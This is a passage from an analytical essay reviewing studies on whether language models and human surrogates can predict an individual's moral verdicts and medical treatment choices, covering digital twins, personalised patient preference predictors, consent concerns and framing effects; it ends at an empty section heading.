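### Which of the questions are moral?

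Some of the survey questions are plainly moral, such as whether sex before marriage is always wrong, almost always wrong, wrong only sometimes or not wrong at all. Others, like those on the death penalty and school prayer, mix morality with politics. Many have nothing to do with morality, such as whether the person has a supervisor at work. Even the moral questions are about a kind of conduct or a policy, whereas the poker night is a particular quarrel.

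Interviews reveal the answers to factual questions far more often than the answers to moral ones. Park and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 read the interview transcripts of 200 participants and label whether each person had stated or implied their answer to each question. For questions about facts and behaviour, participants had stated their answer 32% of the time and at least implied it 70% of the time. For social and moral attitudes, the figures were 1% and 24%. Some of the implied answers were loose inferences. For example, the model inferred a participant's view on the death penalty from their remark that they were very liberal on almost everything.

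The interview raised accuracy over demographics by about 9 points across all questions, and by about 5 points where the transcript neither stated nor clearly implied the answer. About three quarters of the answers on social and moral attitudes fall into the second group, so an interview probably adds closer to 5 points than 9 for a moral question.

On attitude questions, survey answers helped more than interviews, probably because the prompt could include an answer to a closely related question. For example, to predict someone's view of sex before marriage, the model could use their answer about sex between 14- to 16-year-olds. Someone who sees nothing wrong with that is unlikely to condemn premarital sex between adults. A person's past verdicts will often not include such a close match for a new dilemma.

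Accuracy also varies with the number of answer options. With the combined prompt, the model gave the person's exact answer to 63.3% of the questions with graded answers, while people repeated their own answers 72.3% of the time. On yes-or-no questions, which are more like a verdict of "acceptable" or "unacceptable", the model was right 83.8% of the time and people repeated their answers 88.4% of the time.

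The interviews did not improve predictions of what people did with real money. Participants played five economic games. In one, they divided five dollars between themselves and a stranger, and in others they decided whether to trust a partner or contribute to a common pot. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model's average error was 0.27 with demographics and 0.29 with the interview and survey answers. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28. When participants played again two weeks later, their choices differed from their original ones by 0.21.

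The model did learn a little about who would be more generous or trusting than others. Within each game, the correlation between predicted and actual choices averaged 0.04 with demographics and 0.11 with the combined prompt, compared with 0.44 between people's own choices in the two rounds. The transcripts gave some basis for inferring a choice in only 5.5% of cases. This failure may not carry over to verdicts, because giving a verdict costs a person no money. But it is a reason not to treat a prediction of what Luis would call fair as a prediction of how he would act.

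### Why 75.2% is a result about new people

The fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B reached the highest accuracy in the study, 75.2%, when predicting the answers of people it had not been trained on. Park and colleagues trained the model on the interviews and survey answers of about 840 people, including their answers to the target questions, and tested it on the remaining fifth of the participants. They repeated this until everyone had been in the test group.

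Such training shows the model how answers to different questions are related. It might learn that people who describe their faith in a certain way tend to choose "almost always wrong" on premarital sex. Without the training, the same model scored 69.0% with the same information about each person. A conventional statistical method, which combined many small decision trees, also used other people's answers. Its accuracy rose from 57.6% with 25 people's answers to the target question to 69.8% with 200 and 72.6% with 841. It could not make a prediction for a dilemma that nobody else had judged.

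Other people's answers were not enough to predict a person's verdicts well without information about that person. When the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on demographics instead of interviews and surveys, its accuracy was only 62.2%, about three points higher than always giving the most common answer. On Reddit, by contrast, a model with access to other commenters' verdicts on a post needed almost no information about the next commenter to predict their verdict.

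The 72.8% for Claude Opus 5.5 did not depend on training with other participants' answers, so it is a better guide to how well a model could predict answers to a new question. It still isn't a clean test on unseen dilemmas. The General Social Survey dates from 1972, and researchers have published its results many times, so the model may well have learned from its training text how Americans tend to answer these questions.

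### Digital twins and new questions

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested predictions on mostly new questions. The study, led from Columbia University and published in *Science Advances* in 2026, built digital twins of 1,784 Americans. A digital twin is a language model given detailed information about one person to answer in that person's place. Each twin's prompt contained the person's answers to more than 500 questions covering demographics, personality, reasoning ability, economic preferences and classic psychology experiments.

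The same people then took part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share a news article or how they felt about employers who use algorithms to hire. The twins, which ran on the April 2025 version of GPT-4.1, answered the same questions.

| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
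| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Over 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Accuracy here is not the share of answers that the twins got right. It is

1 − average distance between the twin's answer and the person's / length of the scale

If Dana answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6 = 0.833. This partial credit is why random answers score 0.629. Adding the 500 answers to demographics raised accuracy by 0.002, which could easily be due to chance. It did improve the correlation, but only to 0.197, which is still weak.

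An example from Peng and colleagues shows how a model can get better at ranking people without becoming more accurate. Suppose Dana rates something 2 out of 7 and Luis rates it 4. A model that knows only their similar demographics predicts 3 for both. With full information, it predicts 3 for Dana and 5 for Luis. Every prediction is one point off, so accuracy stays the same, but the second pair correctly puts Luis above Dana.

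Whether the better order helps predict a verdict depends on which ratings count as "acceptable". If ratings of 4 or more count, predictions from the full information are right for both Dana and Luis, while predictions from demographics are right only for Dana. If only ratings of 5 or more count, predictions from demographics are right for both, while predictions from the full information are wrong for Luis.

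The 500 answers come from Twin-2K-500, a public dataset that some of the same researchers had helped create and had already used to test digital twins. Peng and colleagues report that the twins in that earlier test were 72% accurate on held-out questions, which was 88% of people's test-retest accuracy, so the retest figure must have been about 82%. The earlier test did not compare the twins with models that knew only demographics, so it could not show how much the 500 answers contributed. The comparison on the 164 new outcomes does show this, but it has no retest figure, so how much room the twins had to improve is unknown.

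### Why do the two studies differ?

Rich information about a person raised accuracy by 12 points in Park and colleagues' study but by almost nothing in Peng and colleagues'. The choice of model does not seem to explain the difference. GPT-4o, which is older than GPT-4.1, gained as much from the interviews and surveys as Claude Opus 5.5 did. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the Twin-2K-500 data. None did better overall than ordinary GPT-4.1 with its randomness turned off, which had a correlation of 0.232.

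Scoring explains more of the difference, especially in the correlations. For personality, Park's team reports a correlation of 0.83 between the predictions from interviews and people's actual scores. This correlation is calculated across the five traits within each person, so it is high if the model can tell that Dana is more agreeable than she is anxious. The Columbia study compares people with one another on each outcome, which requires knowing whether Dana is more agreeable than Luis. Calculated that way, the Park team's personality correlation falls to 0.56, still far above the Columbia study's 0.197.

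The distance measure could also have hidden a real improvement in the Columbia study. To check this, we can apply it to the personality predictions of Park's team. Their average error on a scale from 1 to 5 fell from 0.648 with demographics to 0.467 with the combined prompt. On the Columbia measure, the score rises from 0.838 to 0.883. This gain looks small, but it is more than twenty times the 0.002 gain from the Columbia twins.

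Most of the remaining difference seems to come from how closely the information about a person relates to the questions. Conventional statistical methods show the same contrast. With Park's data, decision trees trained on other participants' answers reached 62.1% from demographics and 72.6% when they also had the person's other survey answers. With the Columbia data, a similar method was only slightly more accurate with the 500 answers than with demographics. Its correlation stayed below 0.29 even after it was trained on 650 people's answers to the question it had to predict. The 500 answers apparently contain little information about many of the new outcomes.

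The value of rich information also depends on the kind of outcome, and it can be very useful for one set of questions and nearly useless for another. In the economic games, Claude Opus 5.5 had the same people's interviews and survey answers as before, but its average correlation was 0.11, lower than that of the Columbia twins.

Peng and colleagues had a related worry about the 2024 version of the interview study. Because its transcripts are not public, outsiders cannot judge how much they overlap with the test questions. The current version partly addresses this by removing near-duplicates and measuring how often the transcripts contain the answers. Three of its authors have since co-founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of people, which is another reason for an independent replication.

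A new moral dilemma probably has more in common with the Columbia outcomes than with another question from the same survey. But the twins' correlations were higher than average for outcomes involving conflict, helping others and judging people, all of which matter in everyday dilemmas. They were lower for political outcomes and for outcomes where one answer would make a person look good. A question about whether it is acceptable to lie to a friend could belong to both the higher and lower groups.

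### Short profiles

A short profile would be cheaper to collect than a two-hour interview, but its usefulness depends on what it describes. Park and colleagues asked participants to describe themselves in a paragraph, as they might to a stranger. One participant wrote about family, sports, nature and restaurants. Claude Opus 5.5 was slightly less accurate when given these paragraphs than when given demographics.

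Much of an interview also adds little accuracy. When the researchers removed a random 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. When a model reduced the transcripts to bullet points, accuracy was 68.7%, so the person's way of speaking contributed little beyond the facts and opinions. For the Columbia twins, a summary worked about as well as the full record of 500 answers, which was about ten times as long.

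These summaries kept information from a much longer record, as did the profiles in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, which a model wrote from people's past ratings. The self-written paragraphs were not based on such a record. To predict Luis's verdicts, it would therefore make more sense to summarise his past judgments of other cases than to ask him to describe himself. However, a profile written from his ratings of one type of question could still leave out what matters for another.

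### Views on fairness and flattering portraits

Profiles of personality and values are of little use if the model gets the person's values wrong. CNews' *Ученые СПбГУ выяснили, какие психологические особенности человека способен воспроизводить ИИ* reports on a study of this problem by St Petersburg State University and two other Russian institutes, published in *IEEE Access*. The researchers interviewed 645 people and gave them questionnaires on personality, values, moral and social attitudes, and material possessions. Five language models, which the report does not name, then used the interviews to predict each person's answers. The researchers compared the predictions with the real results on 38 measures.

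The models did better on traits that show fairly directly in how people talk about themselves, such as religiosity and extraversion, than on hidden anxiety, attitudes to pleasure and ideas about fairness. CNews gives no accuracy figures, so the size of the difference is unclear. The pattern is plausible because people often mention in an interview that they go to church, but their idea of fairness may only become clear when they have to decide whether a brother who did all the caring should inherit more. If so, asking for verdicts on specific cases would reveal more about fairness than spending another hour on a person's life story.

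The models also overestimated people's kindness and honesty, and underestimated their narcissism, manipulativeness, psychopathy and materialism. This may be because people present themselves favourably in interviews and the models don't correct for it. A model that overestimates Luis's kindness may predict that he would forgive someone he would actually condemn.

The Columbia twins had a related bias. On average, they were more likely than the real participants to answer that people are fair and can be trusted, and their answers showed more willingness to pay taxes for everyone's healthcare. Park's simulations based on survey answers also rated other people more favourably than the participants did, but those based only on interviews rated them slightly less favourably. The bias therefore seems to depend on the information in the prompt, so a correction that works for one kind of prompt could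 increase the bias with another.

More text did not reliably improve predictions in the St Petersburg study. For some measures, a shorter, more relevant part of the interview worked better than a longer one. That fits the Reddit results, where well-chosen comments written by the person helped more than random ones.

### Reduced variety

Simulated people differ from one another less than real people do. In the Columbia study, the twins' answers had a smaller standard deviation than people's answers on 154 of the 164 outcomes. In the study by Park and colleagues, the standard deviation of the simulated answers was typically 70% of the real one with the demographic prompt and 87% with the combined prompt.

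For predicting individuals, some of this is unavoidable and even desirable. Suppose a model predicts a rating Y with P, the average rating of everyone about whom it has the same information. This choice makes the average squared error as small as possible. The covariance of P and Y then equals the variance of P, so their correlation is

r = Var(P) / (SD(P) × SD(Y)) = SD(P) / SD(Y)

If the available information allows a correlation of only 0.2, the best predictions should have a standard deviation only a fifth as large as that of people's real answers. Making the predictions vary more would give a more realistic spread of answers but predict individuals less accurately, as happens when a model reproduces a 70/30 split by answering at random in those proportions. A small standard deviation alone therefore isn't evidence that a model predicts individuals badly.

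One concern is that a model will keep giving its default answer even when the person has provided a reason to change it. Park's team tested for this by comparing its simulations with a generic version, which was prompted with no information about anyone. With demographics, the simulation matched the generic version on 75% of answers and the real person on 61%. With the interview and survey answers, it matched the generic version on 64% and the person on 73%. The richer information therefore moved the model away from its default, usually toward the person's own answers.

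The simulated people were also too consistent in their opinions. The average strength of the correlation between two survey answers was 0.12 among real participants, 0.36 among simulations based on demographics and 0.21 with the combined prompt. Political ideology also predicted the simulated answers better than it predicted the real ones. Luis may be strict about loyalty and relaxed about money, but a model given evidence of his strictness may predict strict answers on every topic.

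Two experiments on blame and fairness show how this affects moral reactions. In one, participants read about a nursing-home employee who had switched patients' medications, either deliberately or by mistake. They then chose tasks, and those who had read the deliberate version more often chose tasks about blame and punishment. The standardised difference between the groups was 0.41 among real people, 0.81 among simulations with the combined prompt and 2.52 among simulations with demographics.

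In the other experiment, people imagined missing out on a bonus and expected to be less upset if a fair coin flip had decided the outcome than if another person had. The effect was 0.37 for real people but 2.71 for simulations with the combined prompt. The simulations seem to apply a sensible principle almost everywhere, while many real people make exceptions or don't care. A personalised model needs to identify the verdicts of those people in particular.

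### Reliance on group stereotypes

When a model has little information about Dana, it is reasonable to base its predictions on information about people of her age, background and politics. This becomes stereotyping when the model keeps doing it despite having better information about her. One test is to count how often the personalised prediction and the demographic one are each right on the questions where they differ.

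When given the interview and survey answers, the simulations of Park and colleagues differed from the demographic prediction on about 31% of answers. In those cases the simulations were right 64% of the time and the demographic prediction about 25% of the time. The resulting gain of 0.31 × (64 − 25), or 12 percentage points, accounts for nearly all of the difference in accuracy between the demographic prediction (60.4%) and the simulations (72.8%). When given the short self-descriptions, the simulations differed from the demographic prediction on 25% of answers, but were right on only 39% of these, compared with 42% for the demographic prediction, so the changes slightly lowered accuracy.

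Simulations based on a two-hour interview alone agreed with the demographic prediction more often (72% of answers) than with the real person (69%). The result was the same with survey answers alone. Only the combined prompt produced simulations that agreed more often with the person (73%) than with the demographic prediction (69%).

Peng and colleagues tested digital twins, which are language models given a person's answers to 500 questions. On scales normalised to run from 0 to 1, the twins' answers differed on average by 0.132 from those of models given only demographics, and by 0.252 from those of the real people. Peng and colleagues conclude that the twins rely heavily on demographics and make too little use of the other information. The distances alone do not prove this. People's answers contain random variation that no model can predict, so even an ideal twin's answers would differ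 from the person's. An ideal twin would also stay close to the demographic prediction if the 500 answers revealed little about an outcome, and the results from the statistical methods suggest that they often revealed little.

Predictions in both studies were less accurate for people with less education and lower incomes. In the interview study, the groups that were hardest to predict also changed their own answers most over the two weeks, so part of the gap reflects a lower noise ceiling for those groups. Political moderates were easier to predict than others in the Columbia study but harder with Park's interviews, possibly because of how the predictions were scored. A guess near the middle of the scale is never far from a moderate's answer, so it scores well on a measure of distance, but it can still miss the exact answer.

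## Do models predict a person's choices better than people close to them do?

When a patient can no longer speak, doctors often have to ask someone else what the patient would have wanted. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes S, a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state after a cardiac arrest. She depends on artificial feeding and left no written instructions. Her husband and her parents disagree about whether she would want the feeding to continue.

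In many countries, the person who decides for S, called a surrogate, must follow the standard of substituted judgment. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* (2026) divides this standard into the factual question of what the patient would decide in the present circumstances if she were able to, and the moral claim that others should then decide the same. Under this standard, if S would have wanted the feeding, a surrogate should agree to it even if he thinks it does her no good.

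Studies of how well spouses or friends predict each other's verdicts on moral dilemmas are hard to find. The closest substitute is research on how well surrogates predict patients' treatment choices, though choosing one's own treatment differs from judging someone else's conduct.

### How accurate are surrogates?

The usual figure for how often surrogates correctly predict patients' treatment choices is 68%. It comes from a 2006 review, which *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) summarises. Unconscious patients can't say what they want, so the 16 studies in the review used hypothetical scenarios. Patients who could still decide for themselves said whether they would want treatments such as resuscitation in a given situation, for instance after months in a coma with recovery unlikely. Their surrogates separately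 predicted their answers. The studies compared 19,526 pairs of answers from 2,595 patients and their surrogates. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (2024) gives a similar median of 71% across studies, with results from 33% to 100%.

Shalowitz and colleagues don't report how often patients repeat their own choices, so the noise ceiling is unknown. If patients gave the same answer 80% of the time, the ceiling would be between 80% and 89%. At least 11 of the 32 percentage points by which surrogates fall short of a perfect score would come from the patients' inconsistency.

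Shalowitz and colleagues also tested a simple rule that uses no information about the individual. It predicts that patients want life-saving treatment if they have at least a 1% chance of ending up able to reason, remember and communicate, and refuse it otherwise. The rule is based on surveys of Americans, including one in which 75% would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. On the scenarios where the two could be compared, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and surrogates 78.4%. Both probably scored above 68% because these scenarios were easier. Always guessing the answer that most patients gave would be right at least as often as the rule, and therefore at least as often as the surrogates.

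In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2013), 200 patients imagined having a stroke and made four choices about treatment. Their surrogates predicted 76.5% of these choices correctly, which was less accurate than always guessing the patients' more common answer. The last column of the table shows the accuracy of that guess, calculated from the study's counts.

| Choice | Surrogates | Patients' more common answer |
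|---|---|---|
| Clot-dissolving drug or no treatment | 96% | 97.5% |
| Procedure to remove the clot, or the drug | 87% | 90.5% |
| Standard clinical trial, or the drug | 74% | 78.5% |
| Trial that adapts as results come in, or the drug | 49% | 58% |
| Average | 76.5% | 81% |

The study also reports kappa, a measure that corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

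On the first choice, 97.5% of patients wanted the drug, and surrogates predicted this for 97.5% of them. Surrogates and patients would have agreed about 95.1% of the time even if they had been paired at random. They actually agreed 96% of the time, so kappa was only 0.18. On the fourth choice, kappa was −0.02, so surrogates were no better than chance at telling which patients would join the trial.

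It's unclear whether talking about treatment beforehand helps surrogates predict a patient's choices. The 2006 review found no benefit. *I Wish I Knew* (2025), a study of how well older couples know each other's end-of-life wishes, cites later research in which planning ahead did not make partners more accurate. But the dementia review includes two small studies from the 1990s that suggest a benefit. In one of them, surrogates who had listened to the patient discuss their values made better predictions than those who hadn't.

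Surrogates' own preferences may explain some of their errors. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* (2020) found that people wanted to respect their partner's wishes but could not entirely set aside their own, and suggests that differences in attitudes to risk could explain some wrong predictions. Psychiatric News' *Personal Values Affect Decisions About Life-Sustaining Care for Older Patients* (2026) reports a study in which surrogates' assumptions about life with dementia also seemed to influence their recommendations. Language models have a comparable weakness, because they rely on default answers and group stereotypes.

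### The personalised patient preference predictor

Before anyone proposed using language models, the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler suggested a statistical patient preference predictor. It would use a large survey to relate treatment choices to characteristics such as age and gender. For S, the survey might show that most young women of her background would refuse continued feeding. Critics objected that this would not reveal her own values or reasons.

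Earp and colleagues responded with a personalised version, the P4. They propose to fine-tune a language model on text by or about one patient, such as emails, social media posts, health records and transcribed conversations with doctors. Text about health could appear more often in training so that it counts for more than, say, a shopping history. The model would predict which treatment the patient would choose, how certain they would be, and how much say they would want their family to have. It might predict that S would want the feeding, even if most women like her would not.

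Another version of the P4 would learn from answers the patient gives while still able to decide. The questions could be about hypothetical treatment decisions, or a series of choices that force trade-offs between things the patient values. If the patient can no longer answer, relatives could describe the patient's likely preferences, and the model would combine their answers.

When Peng and colleagues gave a model more than 500 of a person's survey answers, its accuracy on new questions was hardly better than with demographics alone. Earp and colleagues therefore seem too optimistic when they argue that, with enough personal data, the P4's accuracy would not depend on the patient resembling other people. Years of emails about work and holidays could be just as little help in predicting a choice about tube feeding. The version of the P4 that uses answers to questions about treatment decisions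 looks more promising because its data are closer to what it has to predict.

### Tests on treatment choices

Two of the proposal's critics, Starke and Jox, built an early prototype with their colleagues, using somewhat different machine-learning methods from those proposed for the P4. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) quote its mean accuracy as up to 70.6% in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*. The prototype's developers consider this at least as good as typical estimates of surrogates' accuracy in the literature.

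In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues tested GPT-4, a model from 2023, on 50 artificial patients they had generated from the real choices of people with a history of cancer. Each artificial patient chose 48 times between two treatments that differed in expected survival, chance of long-term survival, health limitations and cost. Given 28 of a patient's choices as examples, GPT-4 predicted the other 20 with 70.5% accuracy. In a separate experiment, accuracy rose from 53% with five examples to 64% with ten, and further examples helped less.

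GPT-4 therefore seems to have learned something from the examples, but not necessarily anything specific to one patient. In a later conference abstract, *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, the same researchers say the earlier result of about 70% came from predicting average choices in data where patients had similar preferences. They say it is still unclear whether such models can predict the choices of individuals whose preferences differ.

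A team at the National University of Singapore is developing a P4 that learns from practice scenarios. According to NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, the system tracks how a person's priorities, such as longevity, comfort, independence and not burdening others, change from one situation to another. It then applies them to a new medical scenario, suggests a treatment and shows which priorities led to it. An early prototype agreed with participants 86.7% of the time.

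This is the highest of the three figures, but also the hardest to interpret. The project's page doesn't include the model's name, the number of participants, the number of practice scenarios or a baseline. It is also unclear from the page whether participants chose a treatment before they saw the system's suggestion. If they saw the suggestion first, it could have persuaded some of them to agree with it, which would inflate the 86.7% as a measure of prediction. The team also describes the system as an aid to deliberation, and changing someone's mind may be fine for that purpose.

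None of these results shows that a model predicts better than a relative. Cheng and colleagues call GPT-4's accuracy comparable to that of surrogates, but they tested it on artificial patients, who have no relatives to compare it with. The human benchmark for the *NEJM AI* prototype also came from earlier studies. Surrogates' accuracy ranged from 49% to 96% across the four stroke choices alone, so a model's 70% on one set of questions and surrogates' 68% on another is little evidence that the model is more accurate.

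In their 2026 article, Earp and colleagues also cite an accuracy of about 85%, apparently the normalised figure from the 2024 version of Park and colleagues' interview study. If patients repeated 80% of their treatment choices, surrogates who were right 68% of the time would also have a normalised accuracy of 85%.

A fair comparison would have a model and a relative predict the same person's answers to the same scenarios. Earp and colleagues recommend this, and suggest including people who are close to losing the ability to decide. The comparison would also need a retest of the person's own answers and a baseline that always predicts the majority answer. Earp and colleagues argued in 2024 that a personalized patient preference predictor (P4) would be useful if it were somewhat more accurate than surrogates, whom they describe as barely more accurate than chance. But the simple rule already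 matched surrogates, so a model could beat them without knowing anything about the patient. To justify collecting someone's emails, a P4 should also be more accurate than a predictor based on surveys of other people.

### Consent and old text

Many people who might need a P4 will never have agreed to one. Earp and colleagues list four options for these cases: asking the surrogate for consent, using only public information, going ahead without consent, or not using a P4. They don't choose among these options, but they say early use should follow existing law and ethical standards. For people who can still decide, they want the P4 to be voluntary, with a choice of which data it may use. Someone could exclude posts from ten years ago, for instance. Running the model on a local computer would avoid sending private messages to a company.

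The philosopher Mainz raises a related objection, that people can have strong preferences about how others predict their wishes. Luis might accept a prediction based on his medical questionnaire but not one based on his social media posts. Asking people in advance solves this problem only for those who are asked. Earp and colleagues leave open whether a P4 could infer such preferences from a person's data, but inferring them this way would be circular, because someone would have to run the P4 on Luis's posts to find out whether he objects to that use of them.

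Even with consent, old text may be a poor guide to what a patient would choose now. People write for an audience, and they may answer hypothetical questions in a way that makes them look good. No one can fully check the prediction afterwards either, because a patient who recovers may have changed through the illness and may answer differently than she would have before.

Earp and colleagues reply that relatives and advance directives, the written instructions people leave for such situations, face the same difficulty. They are right that it is no reason to reject only the P4. But the errors need not be equally large. An advance directive at least records what the patient wrote about medical treatment, while a P4 trained on emails has to infer this from text about other things. (Whether S ever had a preference about a situation she had not imagined is a separate problem.)

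### Does a correct guess respect autonomy?

Some critics hold that a correct prediction is not enough, because a decision made for a patient respects her autonomy only if it rests on the reasons and values she would have considered herself, and a machine cannot appreciate those reasons. Earp and colleagues reply that a surrogate can correctly report a patient's wish from a recent conversation without understanding the reasons for it. They argue that few people would think this fails to respect the patient, and they see no reason to demand more of a P4. They add that many patients cannot explain their own preferences either.

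The reply shows that a surrogate doesn't have to understand the patient's reasons. But the surrogate in the example is passing on something the patient said, so the patient's own words have authority over the decision. A P4 that infers a wish from S's emails has no such statement to pass on. Its prediction could be just as accurate, but it would still be only evidence about her wishes. The objection is therefore weaker against a P4 trained on the patient's answers to similar treatment questions, particularly if the patient gave them for this purpose.

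Respecting patients can also mean letting the people they trust decide, but Earp and colleagues cite a survey in which only 21.8% of patients still prioritized family involvement after learning that surrogates often don't know what patients want. Surrogates may see this differently. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported the use of predictors, but a common view was that surrogates, not the patient's preferences, should determine how to decide. The other five would not use a predictor because they had decided according to the patient's best interests.

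Ballantyne and Style, two commentators on the proposal, suggest using the P4 earlier, to draft an advance directive while the person can still read and correct it. This would avoid much of the problem with consent, because the person could reject any prediction. If the person stated their own choices before reading the draft, their corrections would also show how often the model was wrong.

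## Can a verdict be predicted before the person has formed one?

S may never have thought about living on artificial feeding, in which case she had no settled wish for a predictor to recover. Anyone who meets a new kind of dilemma is in a similar position. Suppose Dana's brother is getting married and wants a chatbot trained on their late mother's messages to give a speech in her voice. When he asks Dana, she finds the idea ghoulish and calls it unacceptable. That evening she remembers being moved when an uncle read out a letter from his dead wife at a wedding, and she decides that the speech is acceptable. A week later, an aunt tells her that Dana's mother had wanted the messages deleted, and Dana objects again.

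A model could try to predict Dana's immediate answer, her answer after reflection, or her answer after she learns more or talks with others. A prediction of "unacceptable" would match her answers on the phone and after the conversation with her aunt, but not her answer that evening.

Existing tests measure different kinds of answer. People took around ten seconds over the hard kidney choices, so a model that predicts those choices well is predicting immediate answers. A Reddit commenter may have read many other replies before writing, so a model trained on the forum may be predicting something closer to an answer after discussion. A model that predicts one kind of answer well may not predict another well.

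### Settled values or constructed judgments

On one view, Dana's values determine her verdict before anyone asks for it. She cares about her brother's happiness, sincerity and the wishes of the dead, each to a certain degree, and her answer follows from applying these values to the facts. Her first answer was a mistake because she overlooked something she cared about, and her second rested on incomplete information. A predictor that knew her values and the facts could have worked out her final answer before she did.

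On the other view, Dana constructs the judgment when someone asks her for it. The psychologist Paul Slovic developed this idea for preferences in general. In experiments he ran with Sarah Lichtenstein in the 1970s, people tended to choose a bet with a good chance of a small prize over a bet with a small chance of a large prize, yet put a higher price on the second bet. If they had been consulting a stored value for each bet, they should have ranked the bets the same way when choosing as when pricing. Similarly, Dana's verdict on the speech might depend on whether her brother's question reminds her of her uncle's letter or of a film about ghosts.

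If values settle the verdict, a predictor needs to know the person and the case, and the way someone asks the question matters little. If people construct their verdicts, the predictor also needs to know how the question will reach them. The formula from the start then needs another term, q, for the wording, the order of the questions and the time allowed:

P(v | d, a, T, q)

An answer can be predictable even if the person works it out only when asked. Dana has probably never multiplied 17 by 24, but anyone who knows she can do arithmetic can predict that she will get 408. If she forms moral verdicts in a regular way, for example by comparing a new case with the most similar one she remembers, a model could learn this habit from her past comments. Prediction fails when her verdict depends on something the predictor can't know, such as which memory comes to mind first.

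Good predictions therefore don't show which view is right. The weights that researchers fit to someone's kidney choices may correspond to values the person already had, or they may summarise a regular way in which the person makes up their mind.

### How much wording and order change the answer

Professional philosophers should be a favourable case for the first view, since many have thought about the standard dilemmas for years. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, tested 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects.

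In one scenario, a disease is expected to kill 800 people. One programme saves 200 of them for certain, and the other has a one-in-four chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves no one. Some participants read how many people each programme would save, and others read the same outcomes as numbers of deaths. Across this scenario and a similar one about a nuclear accident, 32% of philosophers chose the gamble when they read about people saved, and 79% chose it when they read about deaths. Among the other academics, the figures were 43% and 83%.

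A predictor can be much more accurate if it is given the wording each person read. If half of the philosophers read each version, 55.5% of them choose the gamble, so always predicting the gamble is right 55.5% of the time. Predicting the gamble for those who read about deaths and the safe programme for those who read about people saved is right (79 + 68) / 2 = 73.5% of the time. This gain of 18 percentage points requires no other information about the individuals. For the other academics, the same calculation gives a gain of seven points.

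These results compare different people, which limits what they show about any individual. The groups differed by 47 percentage points, so at least 47% of the philosophers would have answered differently if they had read the other version first. The share could be as high as 89% if some would have switched in the unexpected direction. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, argue for similar reasons that comparisons between groups cannot establish the extent of framing effects, so they tested four types of framing on the same people.

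The order in which people read the cases also affected their judgments. Participants rated two cases about a runaway boxcar from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). In one, someone saves five people by diverting the boxcar onto a sidetrack, where it kills one person. In the other, someone saves five by pushing a hiker into its path or dropping him there through a trapdoor. The sidetrack case averaged 3.2 when it came first, on the good side of the neutral point of 4, and 4.2 when it came second, slightly on the bad side, a standardised difference of 0.62. Ratings of the hiker case changed less, with averages of 5.5 and 5.2.

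Philosophers, including those who said they already had a stable opinion on the issue, were about as susceptible to wording and order as the other academics. Specialists in ethics appeared somewhat more susceptible to order than other philosophers, though the difference could be due to chance. *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012) had earlier reported the same finding about order and found that the order of the cases also affected which general principles philosophers went on to endorse. In the later study, order had no such effect on philosophers, but 32% of those who had read the trapdoor version said that it is better to do harm in a personal manner, compared with 22% of those who had read the pushing version. Asking people for their principles therefore does not reliably avoid these effects.

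One suggestion is that people who respond to the wording are not being inconsistent, because they take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200 and "600 people will die" to mean at least 600. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the wording should then have had the same effect in the second scenario people read. Instead, people's second answers moved towards those that the first wording had encouraged.

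Researchers also disagree about how far such results generalise. The philosopher Joshua May holds that framing affects only a minority of moral judgments, and only slightly. *Do framing effects debunk moral beliefs?* (McDonald, Yin and colleagues, 2019) criticises his estimates and argues that framing would be a problem even if he were right. Prediction depends on the size of the effect in the particular case. In the boxcar ratings, order affected verdicts on the sidetrack enough that a predictor has to account for it, but it barely affected verdicts on pushing the hiker.

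A predictor probably doesn't need to know everything about the person's surroundings. Psychologists used to group framing with priming, in which a barely noticeable cue supposedly influences a judgment. Knobe (2025), in *Priming Effects Are Fake, but Framing Effects Are Real*, argues that the two should be treated separately. If he is right, a predictor should take account of the question's wording but can ignore faint cues such as the smell of the room.

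### Does reflection produce a steadier verdict?

A person's answer might be easier to predict after reflection, if it then depends more on their values and less on the wording. Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested this by asking half of their participants to consider arguments on both sides, imagine other versions and descriptions of each case, and wait at least 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long as the others, with a median of 98 seconds instead of 49 on the first boxcar case.

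Reflection changed some verdicts. Among participants not told to reflect, 54% rated the two boxcar cases as morally equal, compared with 39% of those who reflected. A model trained on immediate answers would therefore overestimate how often people treat the cases alike after thinking about them. But reflection did not measurably reduce the effects of order or wording, though the study was large enough to detect fairly small reductions.

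A minute and a half is a short time to reconsider a moral question, so the experiment can't show what a week of thought would do. But in studies that repeated sacrificial dilemmas after longer gaps, people who changed their verdicts seldom attributed the change to thought or discussion. Neither result suggests that people reliably reach one considered verdict if given a little more time.

### Talking the case through with a model

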